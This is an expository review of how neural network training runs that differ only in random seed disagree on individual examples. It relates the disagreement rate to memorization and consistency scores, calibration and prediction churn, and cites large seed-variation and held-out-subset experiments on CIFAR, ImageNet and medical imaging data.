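# Disagreement between training runs on atypical and memorized examples

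## What it means for two training runs to disagree on an example

A neural network starts as a large set of random numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of examples. Chance enters this process at several points, so training the same network twice on the same data produces two different sets of weights. The two networks usually reach almost the same accuracy and give the same answer on most new inputs, but they disagree on the rest. Researchers study which inputs the networks disagree on, and whether these are mainly the rare, ambiguous or wrongly labeled cases that a network can fit only by memorizing them.

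Large networks often fit every label in their training set, including the wrong ones. Researchers call this interpolation. Two networks that interpolate the same training set agree on all its labels, however differently they learned them, so any disagreement must appear somewhere other than in their predicted labels for those examples.

### What a seed changes and what it leaves fixed

Training software draws its random numbers from a generator that starts from a single integer, the seed, which determines the sequence of numbers. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, calls everything else the training configuration, which includes the dataset, the network's architecture, and the optimization algorithm and its settings. Two runs of one configuration with different seeds are then independent draws from the same distribution of possible networks.

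For an image classifier, the seed sets the initial weights, the order of the training images, and the random crops and flips (data augmentation) that vary each image. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) also lists random operations inside the network, such as dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step. For language models, the software that van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) used for *PolyPythias*, a set of repeated pretraining runs, shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so a new seed changes which pieces of text appear next to each other, although the collection stays the same.

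Two training runs can differ even when they use the same seed. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports a test in which every random choice in training was the same in each run. On CPUs, the weights were still identical after 10,000 steps, but on GPUs they diverged within 100 steps because the hardware does not do arithmetic in exactly the same way each time.

Such tiny differences matter because training amplifies them. Summers and Dinneen trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and varied one source of randomness at a time. Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.5% to 10.7% of the test images whichever source they varied, so it makes little difference which one a study varies. Changing a single weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent produced nearly as much variation as all the other sources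 together.

Differences in training data can add to the disagreement. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) compared pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10. Pairs that differed only in their initial weights disagreed on 30.7% of test images, while pairs trained on entirely separate images disagreed on 35.4%. The gap is modest, but it matters because many studies of memorization vary the data and the seed together.

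### The claim that larger networks converge

These disagreements are interesting partly because of a broader claim that networks become more alike as they grow. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for this claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They compared representations, the lists of numbers a network uses internally to encode each input, and argued that as models become larger and more capable, their representations increasingly match in which inputs they treat as similar. Two of their proposed reasons directly involve size. Under their capacity hypothesis, a bigger model can express more functions, so two big models are more likely to both reach the best one, while two small models would stop at different approximations. But a bigger model also has more ways to fit the same data. Their simplicity bias hypothesis addresses this objection by proposing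 that training favors simple fits, and favors them more strongly as models grow.

They acknowledged that the evidence left room for doubt. Alignment between language and vision models rose with capability but reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether the remaining gap was noise or real difference. Work in 2026 has narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) re-examined the trend after calibrating the similarity measures. According to Shi, Han and colleagues in *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), the overlap between each input's nearest neighbors still grows with model size after calibration, but most of the growth disappears in centered kernel alignment, which compares all pairwise similarities at once. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds a test of global structure, meaning how separate groups of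 inputs join up, and treats agreement about the actual distances as a further, stricter requirement. The dispute is now about what converges, and the evidence is strongest for local neighborhoods.

These comparisons mostly measure the internal geometry of different models, so they don't settle whether two runs give the same answers. Two networks with similar geometry can still classify a borderline input differently. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing whether networks learn a single function. They compared the outputs of networks of increasing width on individual test inputs. The outputs converged as width grew, and the variance due to the initial weights fell in inverse proportion to width. Consistency weakened late in training on harder tasks, and also when networks went through the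 same data many times, which is when memorization becomes an issue.

If large networks converge on one function, disagreement between runs should shrink toward zero as networks grow, on difficult examples as well as easy ones. If even very large networks kept disagreeing on some examples, the claim would hold only for common patterns, and how a network treats exceptions would still depend partly on chance.

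The spread of accuracy between runs does not measure how often the runs disagree on individual examples. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, accuracy varied between runs with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point, while pairs of networks disagreed on more than a tenth of the images. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) made 18,600 runs that varied only the seed and found that larger image classifiers had fewer outlying runs but no lower spread in performance. They measured performance over a whole test set, so their result does not show whether larger classifiers disagree less on individual images.

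Predicted labels are also a coarse measure of a network's output. If one run gives an image a probability of 0.51 for one of two labels and another run gives it 0.49, they predict different labels even though their outputs are almost identical. Lasting disagreement on labels is therefore evidence against convergence only where the probabilities differ more than slightly. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing the full probability distributions that language models assign to the next token (a word or fragment of a word). Late in training, runs of larger models became more alike again while runs of smaller ones did not, but convergence was less reliable on infrequent tokens than on frequent ones.

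### Typical and difficult examples

A dataset of household objects might have a class called "kettle". Most of its images, hundreds of them, show similar metal kettles with a spout and a handle. These are typical examples. One image shows a ceramic kettle in the shape of a hen. Its label is correct, but it is atypical because nothing else in the class resembles it. Another shows a spouted pot half hidden behind a toaster. This example is ambiguous, since the dataset also has a "teapot" class and either label is defensible. A third image shows a watering can, so its "kettle" label is wrong and the example is mislabeled. The atypical, ambiguous and mislabeled images form the tail of the class, the minority whose labels a network cannot predict reliably from the rest of the data.

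Training runs that have never seen these four images will probably all get the typical kettle right. They may call the hen a jug, an ornament or a kettle, depending on which features each run happened to rely on, and they may split between two labels on the half-hidden pot. If the dataset has plenty of watering cans, every run will probably call the watering can a watering can, which is scored as an error because the image is mislabeled. Runs can therefore disagree a lot on a tail example or not at all.

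Real datasets contain all of these. In *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked at the images that networks most often got wrong when those images were left out of training. They annotated the images as possibly mislabeled, ambiguous or atypical in form, with the last group including a fallen bottle and a burning forest. They also found that more training data did not help with the ambiguous images. As the data grew, its regularities pulled the prediction toward the wrong label, much as children start to say "goed" after learning the rule for English past tenses. These categories rest on human inspection and their boundaries are soft, so one viewer may see an odd kettle where another sees a teapot.

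### Three scores

Memorization has several meanings in machine learning. The most useful one here compares a network that has seen an example with a network that has not. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, took the definition from earlier theoretical work by Feldman:

memorization score = P(given label, example included) − P(given label, example left out)

Each term is the probability, over the randomness of training, that a run predicts the example's given label. If all runs call the ceramic hen a kettle when it is in the training set, and 15% do when it is absent, its score is 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. For a typical kettle, the two probabilities might be 1 and 0.99, which gives a score of 0.01. A high score means that the network predicts the label because it was trained on that example.

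For an interpolating network the first term is 1, whatever the example. The definition then reduces to

memorization score ≈ 1 − held-out accuracy

where held-out accuracy is the share of runs that predict the given label without having trained on the example. The shortcut fails for networks that do not fit their training data. If a small network gets an example right in 40% of runs with it and 30% without it, the score is only 0.10, although the example is plainly hard. Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues (2023), in *What do larger image classifiers memorise?*, met both situations. Their larger networks fitted CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, almost perfectly, but their networks for the much larger ImageNet collection did not.

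The consistency score, or C-score, is built from the left-out term alone. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues define a consistency profile, which is the probability that a network trained on *n* other examples predicts the given label, as a function of *n*. Accuracy on a typical kettle is high after a few training images, whereas accuracy on the hen stays low even when *n* is large. The C-score is the average of this profile over training-set sizes. With only one size, it is the held-out accuracy at that size, and for an interpolating network it equals one minus the memorization score. With several sizes, the C-score also reflects how much data the networks needed, so this equality is no longer exact.

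Computing either score exactly would mean removing each example in turn and retraining many times. In practice, researchers train each network on a random subset of the data and test it on the examples left out. A drawback is that these networks differ in their training data as well as their seeds.

A C-score can be low because the runs scatter over several labels or because they agree on a label other than the given one. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) separates these cases with a score that doesn't depend on the given label. The score, called consensus-consistency, is the share of runs that predict the consensus class, which is the label most runs predict for an unseen input. The watering can has a C-score near 0 and a consensus-consistency near 1. In the paper's CIFAR-10 results, networks also repeatedly gave some examples the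 same wrong label.

### The disagreement rate for one example

Suppose many runs each predict a label for one input, and let *q*ₖ be the share that predict label *k*. Pick two runs at random. The chance that both predict *k* is *q*ₖ², so the chance that they agree on some label is the sum of these squares, and the chance that they disagree is

D = 1 − Σ *q*ₖ²

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues write the same quantity as the sum of *q*ₖ(1 − *q*ₖ), which is equal because the shares add up to 1. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, derive it more simply and point out that it is also the error one would expect of the runs if their vote shares were the true probabilities of the labels.

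If there are only two labels and *p* is the share of runs that predict the given label, the formula becomes 1 − *p*² − (1 − *p*)², or 2*p*(1 − *p*). The table shows this value for an example withheld from training, alongside the memorization score for an interpolating network.

| Share of runs predicting the given label (*p*) | Memorization score (1 − *p*) | Consensus-consistency | Disagreement rate |
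|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0198 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Disagreement is greatest when the runs split evenly and decreases as the split becomes more uneven in either direction, whereas memorization keeps rising as *p* falls. For the watering can in the bottom row, every run has to memorize the label "kettle" to fit it, but no two runs disagree about the image when it is withheld. Ranking examples by memorization score therefore does not rank them by disagreement.

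A low memorization score limits disagreement. Since D is at most 1 − *p*², it is at most twice the memorization score of an interpolating network. An example with a score of 0.01 can produce disagreement in at most 2% of pairs, however many labels there are. Runs can therefore disagree substantially on a held-out example only if networks would have to memorize it to some degree. Experiments are needed to find out how many heavily memorized examples actually produce disagreement.

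With more than two labels, the C-score is even less informative about disagreement. Take an example in a ten-class dataset that no run gets right. If all the runs predict the same wrong label, D is 0. If their predictions are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, D is 8/9. The C-score is 0 in both cases, while consensus-consistency is 1 in the first and 1/9 in the second.

Jordan trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times with different seeds, and 36.2% of the networks classified test image 776 correctly. If two of these networks are picked at random, the chance that exactly one is correct is about 46% (2 × 0.362 × 0.638). The chance that they predict different labels is at least that high, because two incorrect networks can also predict different labels.

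Averages over a test set hide how disagreement varies between examples. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the average disagreement between two runs nearly equals their average error, but they warn that this equality does not hold on individual examples. Disagreement exceeds error on a sizable fraction of examples and falls below it on another sizable fraction, and the two roughly cancel. The average match depends on calibration, meaning that when 70% of runs predict a label, it is correct about 70% of the time. Kirsch and Gal found that calibration gets worse as disagreement increases. An average rate can therefore show how much two runs differ, but finding the examples on which they differ takes repeated predictions on each one.

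### Where disagreement on a memorized example can appear

Two interpolating networks that have both trained on the ceramic hen will both call it a kettle, so comparing their labels for it shows no disagreement. There are four other places to look for disagreement, and a result from one does not automatically carry over to another.

The most direct approach is to compare the runs' predictions on an example when it is withheld from training. The scores and the disagreement formula then apply unchanged. The result shows how runs would predict the example from the rest of the data. This is informative about the example, but it describes networks that never had to memorize it.

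Training runs can also differ in when they learn an example, and the finished networks may show no sign of this difference. *When Deep Classifiers Agree* (2021) describes training five networks on the same data and recording, after each pass through it, which examples each network classified correctly. The overlap among these lists is meaningful only if it exceeds what accuracy alone forces. If five networks are each 90% accurate, all five must classify at least half of the examples correctly, because their errors can cover at most the other half. At 80% accuracy, their errors could cover every example, so there need not be any example that all five classify correctly. For single examples, Baldock and colleagues measure the training step from which the network's prediction no longer changes.

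Memorized examples can also affect behavior on unseen inputs. One run may have associated the hen's label with its spout and another with its glaze. Both runs label the hen correctly but disagree on a glazed ceramic duck without a spout. Feldman and Zhang measure this kind of effect as influence, which is the accuracy on a particular test example with a particular training example included, minus the accuracy without it. An ordinary test set also reveals such differences, but not which training example caused them.

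Language models add a fourth possibility. They do not fit all the text they train on, so two runs can disagree on the training data itself, with one reproducing a passage and the other failing to. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a common test, which gives the model a passage from its training data up to the last 50 tokens and checks whether it produces those 50 exactly. Larger models passed more often.

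A model can recall an example in this sense even when the example's memorization score is low. For instance, a model may complete a widely copied license text whether or not a given copy was in its training data, and that copy's score would then be close to zero. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that new models pretrained without the previously memorized sequences still completed some of them. The number of these completed sequences was fairly stable across repeated runs, but the overlap between runs was not very high.

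## Repeating training with only the seed changed

The most direct way to find disagreement is to train one configuration many times, changing only the seed, and compare the runs' predictions on held-out examples.

### 60,000 runs of one configuration

In 2023, Jordan repeated training with only the seed changed on an unusually large scale, using a nine-layer image classifier and CIFAR-10. Jordan made 60,000 runs at each of four training lengths (0, 4, 16 and 64 epochs) and recorded every network's predictions on the 10,000 test images. An epoch is one pass through the training images, so the 0-epoch networks were untrained and served as a baseline.

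Longer training reduced the variation in accuracy between runs. The standard deviation was 0.56 percentage points after 4 epochs, 0.19 after 16 and 0.15 after 64. The 60,000 networks trained for 64 epochs averaged 94.42% accuracy, and the best scored 1.4 points higher than the worst.

To test whether the best runs were better than the rest, Jordan split the test images in half. The quarter of the 64-epoch runs that scored highest on one half beat the average on the other half by only 0.02 points, so their lead on the first half came almost entirely from luck with those particular images. Jordan estimated that with an unlimited test set, accuracy would vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.033 points.

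This led to a hypothesis about single images. Let *ε*ᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify test image *i*. Errors are independent if knowing that a run got one image wrong says nothing about whether it got another wrong. A run's test score then behaves like the result of tossing 10,000 biased coins, one per image, each with its own chance *ε*ᵢ of landing on "error". For *n* test images, the variance of the error rate across runs would be

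variance = (1/*n*²) Σ *ε*ᵢ(1 − *ε*ᵢ)

For the 64-epoch runs, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan observed 0.149. For the 4-epoch runs, it predicts 0.22, but Jordan observed 0.56, so the hypothesis fails for short training. Networks trained this briefly still differ in overall quality, and a better one tends to do better on many images at once.

Test images 776 and 796 are an example of independence for a single pair. Of the 60,000 long runs, 36.2% classified image 776 correctly and 60.7% did so for image 796. If the two errors are independent, 0.362 × 0.607, or 21.97%, of runs should get both right. The actual share was 21.83%, a difference small enough to be chance. A run that gets one of these difficult images right is no more likely than any other run to get the other right.

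Among the nearly 50 million pairs of test images, Jordan found only five that departed from independence by 2 percentage points or more. This count is limited evidence of independence, because most CIFAR-10 images are ones that almost every run gets right, and two such images cannot depart from independence by that much. The close match between the predicted and observed spread is better evidence.

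### Why steady accuracy can hide unsteady predictions

Jordan's predicted standard deviation of 0.145 points means that *ε*ᵢ(1 − *ε*ᵢ) averages about 0.021 over the test images. The chance that exactly one of two runs of similar accuracy classifies an image correctly is twice that, or 4.2%, so this happens on about 420 of the 10,000 images. Each run is correct on roughly half of these, so the two scores typically differ by only about 20 images.

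The same figures show that errors are concentrated on a minority of images. If runs misclassified every image equally often, a second run would repeat only about 5.6% of the first run's errors. The actual share is about 62%. Most of a run's errors are therefore on images that other runs also tend to get wrong, while the rest depend on the seed.

Researchers have two names for this instability. Milani Fard, Cormier and colleagues introduced "prediction churn" in 2016 for the share of predictions that change when engineers retrain a classifier. Marx and colleagues (2020) used "predictive multiplicity" for cases where several models fit the data about equally well but give conflicting predictions for some individuals. Researchers often call the set of near-equal models the Rashomon set, after a 2001 article by the statistician Leo Breiman. Churn usually compares two models, whereas multiplicity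 concerns the whole set, and this difference affects the numbers that studies report.

### Why disagreement roughly equals test error

Two networks that each have a test error of 10% could disagree on anywhere from 0% of examples, if they make identical errors, to 20%, if their errors never overlap. In practice they disagree on close to 10%. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, reported that two classifiers trained on separate samples of data agreed with each other about as often as either agreed with the true labels. This held approximately for neural networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for kernel methods (older classifiers that compare inputs by similarity) and for decision trees on 92 small datasets.

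Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues then showed that it nearly holds when the two networks learn from the same data and differ only in the seed. This was unexpected, because training on the same data should make two networks more alike. The table gives their results for networks trained on 10,000 images.

| Dataset | What differed between the runs | Test error | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Initial weights | 33.7% | 30.7% |
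| CIFAR-10 | Training images | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Initial weights | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Training images | 68.2% | 69.8% |

Runs trained on the same data disagreed with each other somewhat less often than they misclassified test examples, especially on CIFAR-100. Across many settings of network width, learning rate and other hyperparameters, test error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement rate. A single pair of runs was usually enough to show this relationship.

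The share of runs that get an input wrong takes many values between the extremes. Nakkiran and Bansal therefore rejected an explanation that divides inputs into easy ones, which every run gets right, and hard ones, on which every run guesses at random. Under that explanation, error and disagreement would be equal because a random guess on a hard input matches the true label exactly as often as it matches another random guess.

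Jiang and colleagues instead attributed the equality to the calibration of the ensemble of runs. In a calibrated ensemble, the share of runs that vote for a label matches how often that label is correct.

The derivation is short for two classes, A and B. Take all the inputs for which a share *q* of runs predicts A. Two runs picked at random disagree on such an input with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), by the formula for the disagreement rate. Calibration means that a share *q* of these inputs truly belongs to A, and on those a run is wrong with probability 1 − *q*. The remaining share, 1 − *q*, belongs to B, and there a run is wrong with probability *q*. The average error in the group is therefore

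*q*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)*q* = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

which is the disagreement rate. Since the two quantities match in every group, they also match over the whole test set. With more classes, both become the average of Σ *q*ₖ(1 − *q*ₖ). In effect, the true label behaves like the vote of one more run.

The derivation also shows why the equality does not hold for single examples. Suppose 70% of runs predict A for each input in a group. Every input has a disagreement rate of 0.42. The inputs that belong to A have an error rate of 0.3, and those that belong to B have an error rate of 0.7. The error rate averages 0.42 over the group, but no single input has that rate. Error exceeds disagreement on the inputs that most runs misclassify, which a network would have to memorize most strongly if they were in its training set.

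Jordan used the same assumption to predict how much accuracy varies between runs. For two classes, the variance contributed by one input is *q*(1 − *q*), half its disagreement rate. If errors are independent, the variance of the error rate on *n* test examples should be about the average error divided by 2*n*. Jordan tested this on the 511 ways of sorting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and the formula accounted for 99.6% of the variation across tasks in the observed spread. Calibrated runs should therefore differ somewhat in test accuracy even if they are all equally good.

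### Where the equality fails

Kirsch and Gal objected that the equality between disagreement and expected error follows almost directly from the calibration assumption. If the vote shares match the true label probabilities on average, as calibration requires, then disagreement is the expected error. The proof also does not require separately trained networks, since it applies equally to the probabilities that a single network outputs.

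They also pointed out a circularity. The result is appealing in practice because it estimates test error without labels, using only disagreement between the networks' predictions. But one can trust the estimate only after checking that the ensemble is calibrated on the data in question, and that check requires labels. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to their paper after seeing a draft of the criticism.

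Calibration also gets worse where the estimate would be most useful. Kirsch and Gal trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its test images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same classes. As they included images with more disagreement, three measures of calibration error rose on both test sets. But the gap between test error and disagreement levelled off, and error kept rising almost linearly with disagreement. Error therefore tracks disagreement more closely than calibration alone can explain. Similarly, in the original paper, error and disagreement differed by only 3 percentage points for CIFAR-10 runs with different initial weights, although the paper's theorem allows a difference of up to 9.8.

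The clearest failures occur under distribution shift, when the test data comes from a different source than the training data. Jiang and colleagues used a dataset that shows the same seven classes as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet and trained them further on one style. Networks trained on photographs misclassified 67.2% of the cartoons but disagreed on only 21.0% of them. On sketches, the figures were 71.8% and 25.0%. The runs had learned the same patterns from photographs and made the same mistakes on drawings.

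A shift does not always have this effect. Networks trained on cartoons misclassified 25.6% of paintings and disagreed on 25.3%. The disagreement rates were all between 21% and 26%, so nobody could have told the reliable case from the misleading ones without labels.

Errors also stop being independent under distribution shift. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varied, after removing the variation caused by a finite test set. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on images like those in the training set and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, a collection of drawings. Runs with nearly the same accuracy on familiar images can therefore differ more on unfamiliar ones. Jordan found a similar exception in the unstable fine-tuning of a large BERT language model.

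### Conflicting diagnoses from equally accurate models

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) measured how often a patient's diagnosis would depend on the seed in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*. They used five medical image datasets: abdominal CT scans, blood cell images, breast ultrasounds, X-rays and OCT scans, which use light to image tissue. They trained four network architectures 50 times each on every dataset, plus another 500 models to compare network sizes, for a total of 1,500 models.

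Every run started from a network already trained on ImageNet, and only the initial weights of the last layer differed. This is a small change, so the results may understate how much fully independent runs would disagree.

The researchers first checked whether the models were equally good. In each group of 50, they calculated how much less accurate than the best model another would have to be before a statistical test at the 95% level could tell them apart. Only two of the 1,000 models in the main experiment were distinguishably worse. But the test sets were sometimes too small to separate models with quite different measured accuracy. For one architecture on the breast ultrasounds, accuracy ranged over as much as 16% without any model failing the test. "Equally valid" here means that the available data gives no good reason to prefer one model. Choosing the model with the best validation score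 did not help, since validation scores predicted test scores poorly.

The study defined adjusted pairwise prediction agreement (APPA) to measure stability for each patient. APPA is the probability that two models picked at random give the same diagnosis, rescaled according to the number of models and possible diagnoses. It equals 1 when all the models agree and 0 when they are split as evenly as possible. APPA is therefore the disagreement rate on a reversed and stretched scale.

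The share of patients with an APPA below 1 ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. A patient's APPA falls below 1 if even one of the 50 models disagrees with the rest, though two models chosen at random would then still agree 96% of the time. The 50% figure therefore does not mean that the models were close to evenly split on half of the patients.

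Disagreement was concentrated on particular patients. Agreement was high on cases that most models diagnosed correctly, partly because models that are all correct must agree. Cases where the models agreed on a wrong diagnosis are more informative. The researchers propose sending patients to a human expert when an ensemble of models lacks consensus. This catches diagnoses that depend on the seed but misses errors that every model makes.

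### Which source of randomness matters most

Earlier studies disagreed about which source of randomness affects predictions most. In Jordan's summary, two found that initial weights mattered more than data order, and a third found the opposite. Summers and Dinneen found that varying any one source had nearly the same effect as varying all of them. Jordan's own tests suggest that the length of training explains part of the disagreement. After 4 epochs, changing only the initial weights gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.38 points, compared with 0.45 when every source varied. After 64 epochs, the two figures were 0.158 and 0.160.

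Jordan repeated Summers and Dinneen's test of changing a single weight, this time multiplying it by 1.001. After 128 epochs of training, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, almost as many as the 5.19% for networks trained with different seeds. In short training runs, changing the weight caused less disagreement than changing the seed, 7.0% to 7.5% compared with about 8.5%.

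Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, found that the answer also depends on the task. They trained three pools of 100 networks, varying only the initial weights in one, only the data order in another and only the dropout pattern in the third, and a fourth pool in which they varied all three. They measured ambiguity, the share of test examples on which at least two of the near-best networks gave different predictions.

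On three datasets of tabular measurements, such as acoustic features of spoken letters, initial weights generally caused the most ambiguity. Varying all three sources of randomness together caused about as much ambiguity as varying the initial weights alone. On two image datasets, the effects of the three sources differed much less. Ambiguity reached about 50% on CIFAR-10 but usually stayed below 20% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures.

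The CIFAR-10 ambiguity figure is high for networks with an accuracy of about 86%. Like the count of patients with an APPA below 1, ambiguity can only grow as more models are compared. If disagreement roughly equals error, two of these networks would differ on about 14% of images. Ambiguity counts every example on which any of the models disagree, while the disagreement rate measures how often two models disagree on average.

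Maps of disagreement for each test example show that, on several datasets, a small group of examples accounted for most of the disagreement and the rest were stable. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, disagreement was spread over a broader part of the test set. Networks that gave the same prediction also often relied on different input features, particularly when their initial weights differed, so agreement on a label doesn't prove that two runs learned the same rule.

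The contrast between tabular and image data has several possible causes. Apicella and colleagues used simple fully connected networks for the tables and a convolutional network for the images, and they acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also differed, at 0.001 for the tables and 0.1 for the images.

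In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10, varying the scale of the initial weights rather than just the seed. With plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, average test accuracy differed by 26.5 points between initial scales, although every network fitted more than 99.5% of its training labels. Training for 5,000 epochs barely changed the gap, but it disappeared with a well-tuned procedure that included a learning rate of 0.1.

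A slow training procedure can thus preserve the influence of the starting point, which may partly explain why initial weights mattered more in the tabular experiments. However, the study compared average accuracies, so it does not show that the well-tuned networks agreed on individual images. Jordan's results suggest they would not, since even a tiny change to one weight led to different predictions in well-trained networks.

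The training procedure can also change how much runs vary without changing their average accuracy. Jordan weakened a CIFAR-10 classifier in two ways, by removing 80% of the training images and by removing data augmentation. Both reduced average accuracy to 87.5%, but the variance between runs was 3.5 times higher without augmentation. Jordan could not explain why.

For small datasets, the choice of training examples may matter more than any of these sources. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained classifiers on nine chemistry and materials datasets with between 304 and 4,658 training examples. For each run they drew a new sample of the training set with replacement, so some examples appeared several times and others not at all. Depending on the dataset, accuracy differed between two runs by an average of 1.3 to 4.2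 points, but 8.0% to 21.8% of test predictions changed class.

Averaging several networks trained on the same sample with different seeds did not reliably reduce this churn, but averaging five networks trained on different samples reduced it by 40% to 54%. Much of the churn therefore came from the choice of training examples, and experiments that change only the seed cannot detect that part.

These datasets also show that error and disagreement rates can differ without any deliberate shift in the test data. On all nine, the error rate was about 1.3 to 1.9 times the churn. The runs shared many of their errors, perhaps because any two samples had about 40% of the training examples in common. The examples that changed class were fairly predictable. When Prastalo and Jablonka retrained a model once and ranked test examples by how much its predictions changed, the top 30% contained between 58%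 and 100% of the class changes.

### Unstable test examples and memorized training examples

Seed-only experiments show which held-out examples the runs disagree on, but not why. Kirsch and Gal note that the disagreement rate combines two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from the input itself, as with a pot that could be a kettle or a teapot. The other comes from the model's limited knowledge, as with a kettle unlike any in the training set. Both can split the runs in the same proportions, so the rate alone cannot distinguish ambiguous examples from atypical ones.

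The design also doesn't show what role memorization plays. Suppose half of the runs call a hen-shaped kettle in the test set a kettle. The training set may contain a similar kettle that every run memorized but only some runs generalized from. Or it may contain no such kettle, and the runs split because of other features, such as spouts and glazes. All the runs trained on the same images and fitted nearly all of their labels, so their predictions can't distinguish these two explanations. Researchers have to remove the similar kettle from the training set and train again.

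## Training many models with examples withheld

Retraining without each training image in turn is not practical. Measuring an accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes about 100 runs for each image, so the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100 would need about five million runs.

### Using each model to test every example it missed

In 2020, Feldman and Zhang found a way to share runs between examples. They trained each model on a random subset of the data, so that it could serve as a test for every example outside that subset. The procedure has four steps:

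1. Draw a random 70% of the training set and train a model on it.
2. Repeat this thousands of times with new subsets. They trained 4,000 models each for CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 2,000 for ImageNet.
3. Record every model's prediction for every image in the full training set, including the 30% that the model never saw.
4. For each image, take the accuracy of the models that trained on it and subtract the accuracy of the models that did not. The result is the image's estimated memorization score.

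About 2,800 models were trained on each CIFAR-100 image, and about 1,200 were not. Researchers can also use the same models to estimate influence if they record the models' predictions on the test images.

The saving comes from the fact that the error does not depend on the number of images. If *t* is the number of models and *p* is the smaller of the two shares (here the 30% left out), the expected squared error of a score is at most

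1/(*pt*) + 1/((1 − *p*)*t*)

plus a term that is negligible at these sizes. For 4,000 models this gives a typical error of at most 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1, and for 2,000 models at most 0.049. The error is smaller for most images because nearly all the models in a group give the same answer.

Training each model on 70% of the data is a compromise. Larger subsets would bring the estimate closer to the effect of removing a single image from the full dataset, but would leave fewer models trained without each image. Using only 70% probably makes the scores a little too high. On CIFAR-100, test accuracy was about 76% with all the training data and 72.3% with 70% of it, so some images that look hard to predict from a subset would be easier to predict from the full dataset.

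Researchers still use this estimator, often with fewer models. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) used 100 models, each trained on 80% of the data, so each example was withheld from only about 20 models. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) shows that the scores change with the number of classes, the number of examples and the architecture. An example's memorization score is therefore specific to a dataset and a kind of network.

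### How many examples networks memorize

About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of 0.3 or more. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 images scored above 0.25. There was much less memorization on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples. Images with scores near 0 were clearly typical of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabeled.

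Feldman and Zhang then retrained networks without the memorized images. Removing the 32% of ImageNet with the highest memorization scores lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points for removing the same number of images at random. The memorized group was more useful than a random one, even though it included mislabeled images. This is probably because most randomly chosen images are easy and the network doesn't need them.

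They also looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 35 such pairs on MNIST, 1,015 on CIFAR-100 and 1,641 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of these depended on only one training image. The paired images usually looked alike. When the effect exceeded 40 points, the two images were almost always near duplicates or photographs from the same series.

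To measure the combined effect of these training images, Feldman and Zhang trained 100 CIFAR-100 networks with them and 100 without them. Removing them lowered overall test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 affected test images fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Memorizing these images therefore helped mostly on a few similar test images, as one would expect from Feldman's earlier theorem on the value of memorizing rare cases.

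Only half of the runs recognize the hen-shaped kettle in the test set. These figures suggest that a similar kettle in the training set can make a large difference to how often runs get it right. But even with the lookalikes in the training set, networks got the affected test images right only 72% of the time on average. Some runs probably memorize a training image without generalizing to its lookalike, although the average doesn't show how the successes are divided among images.

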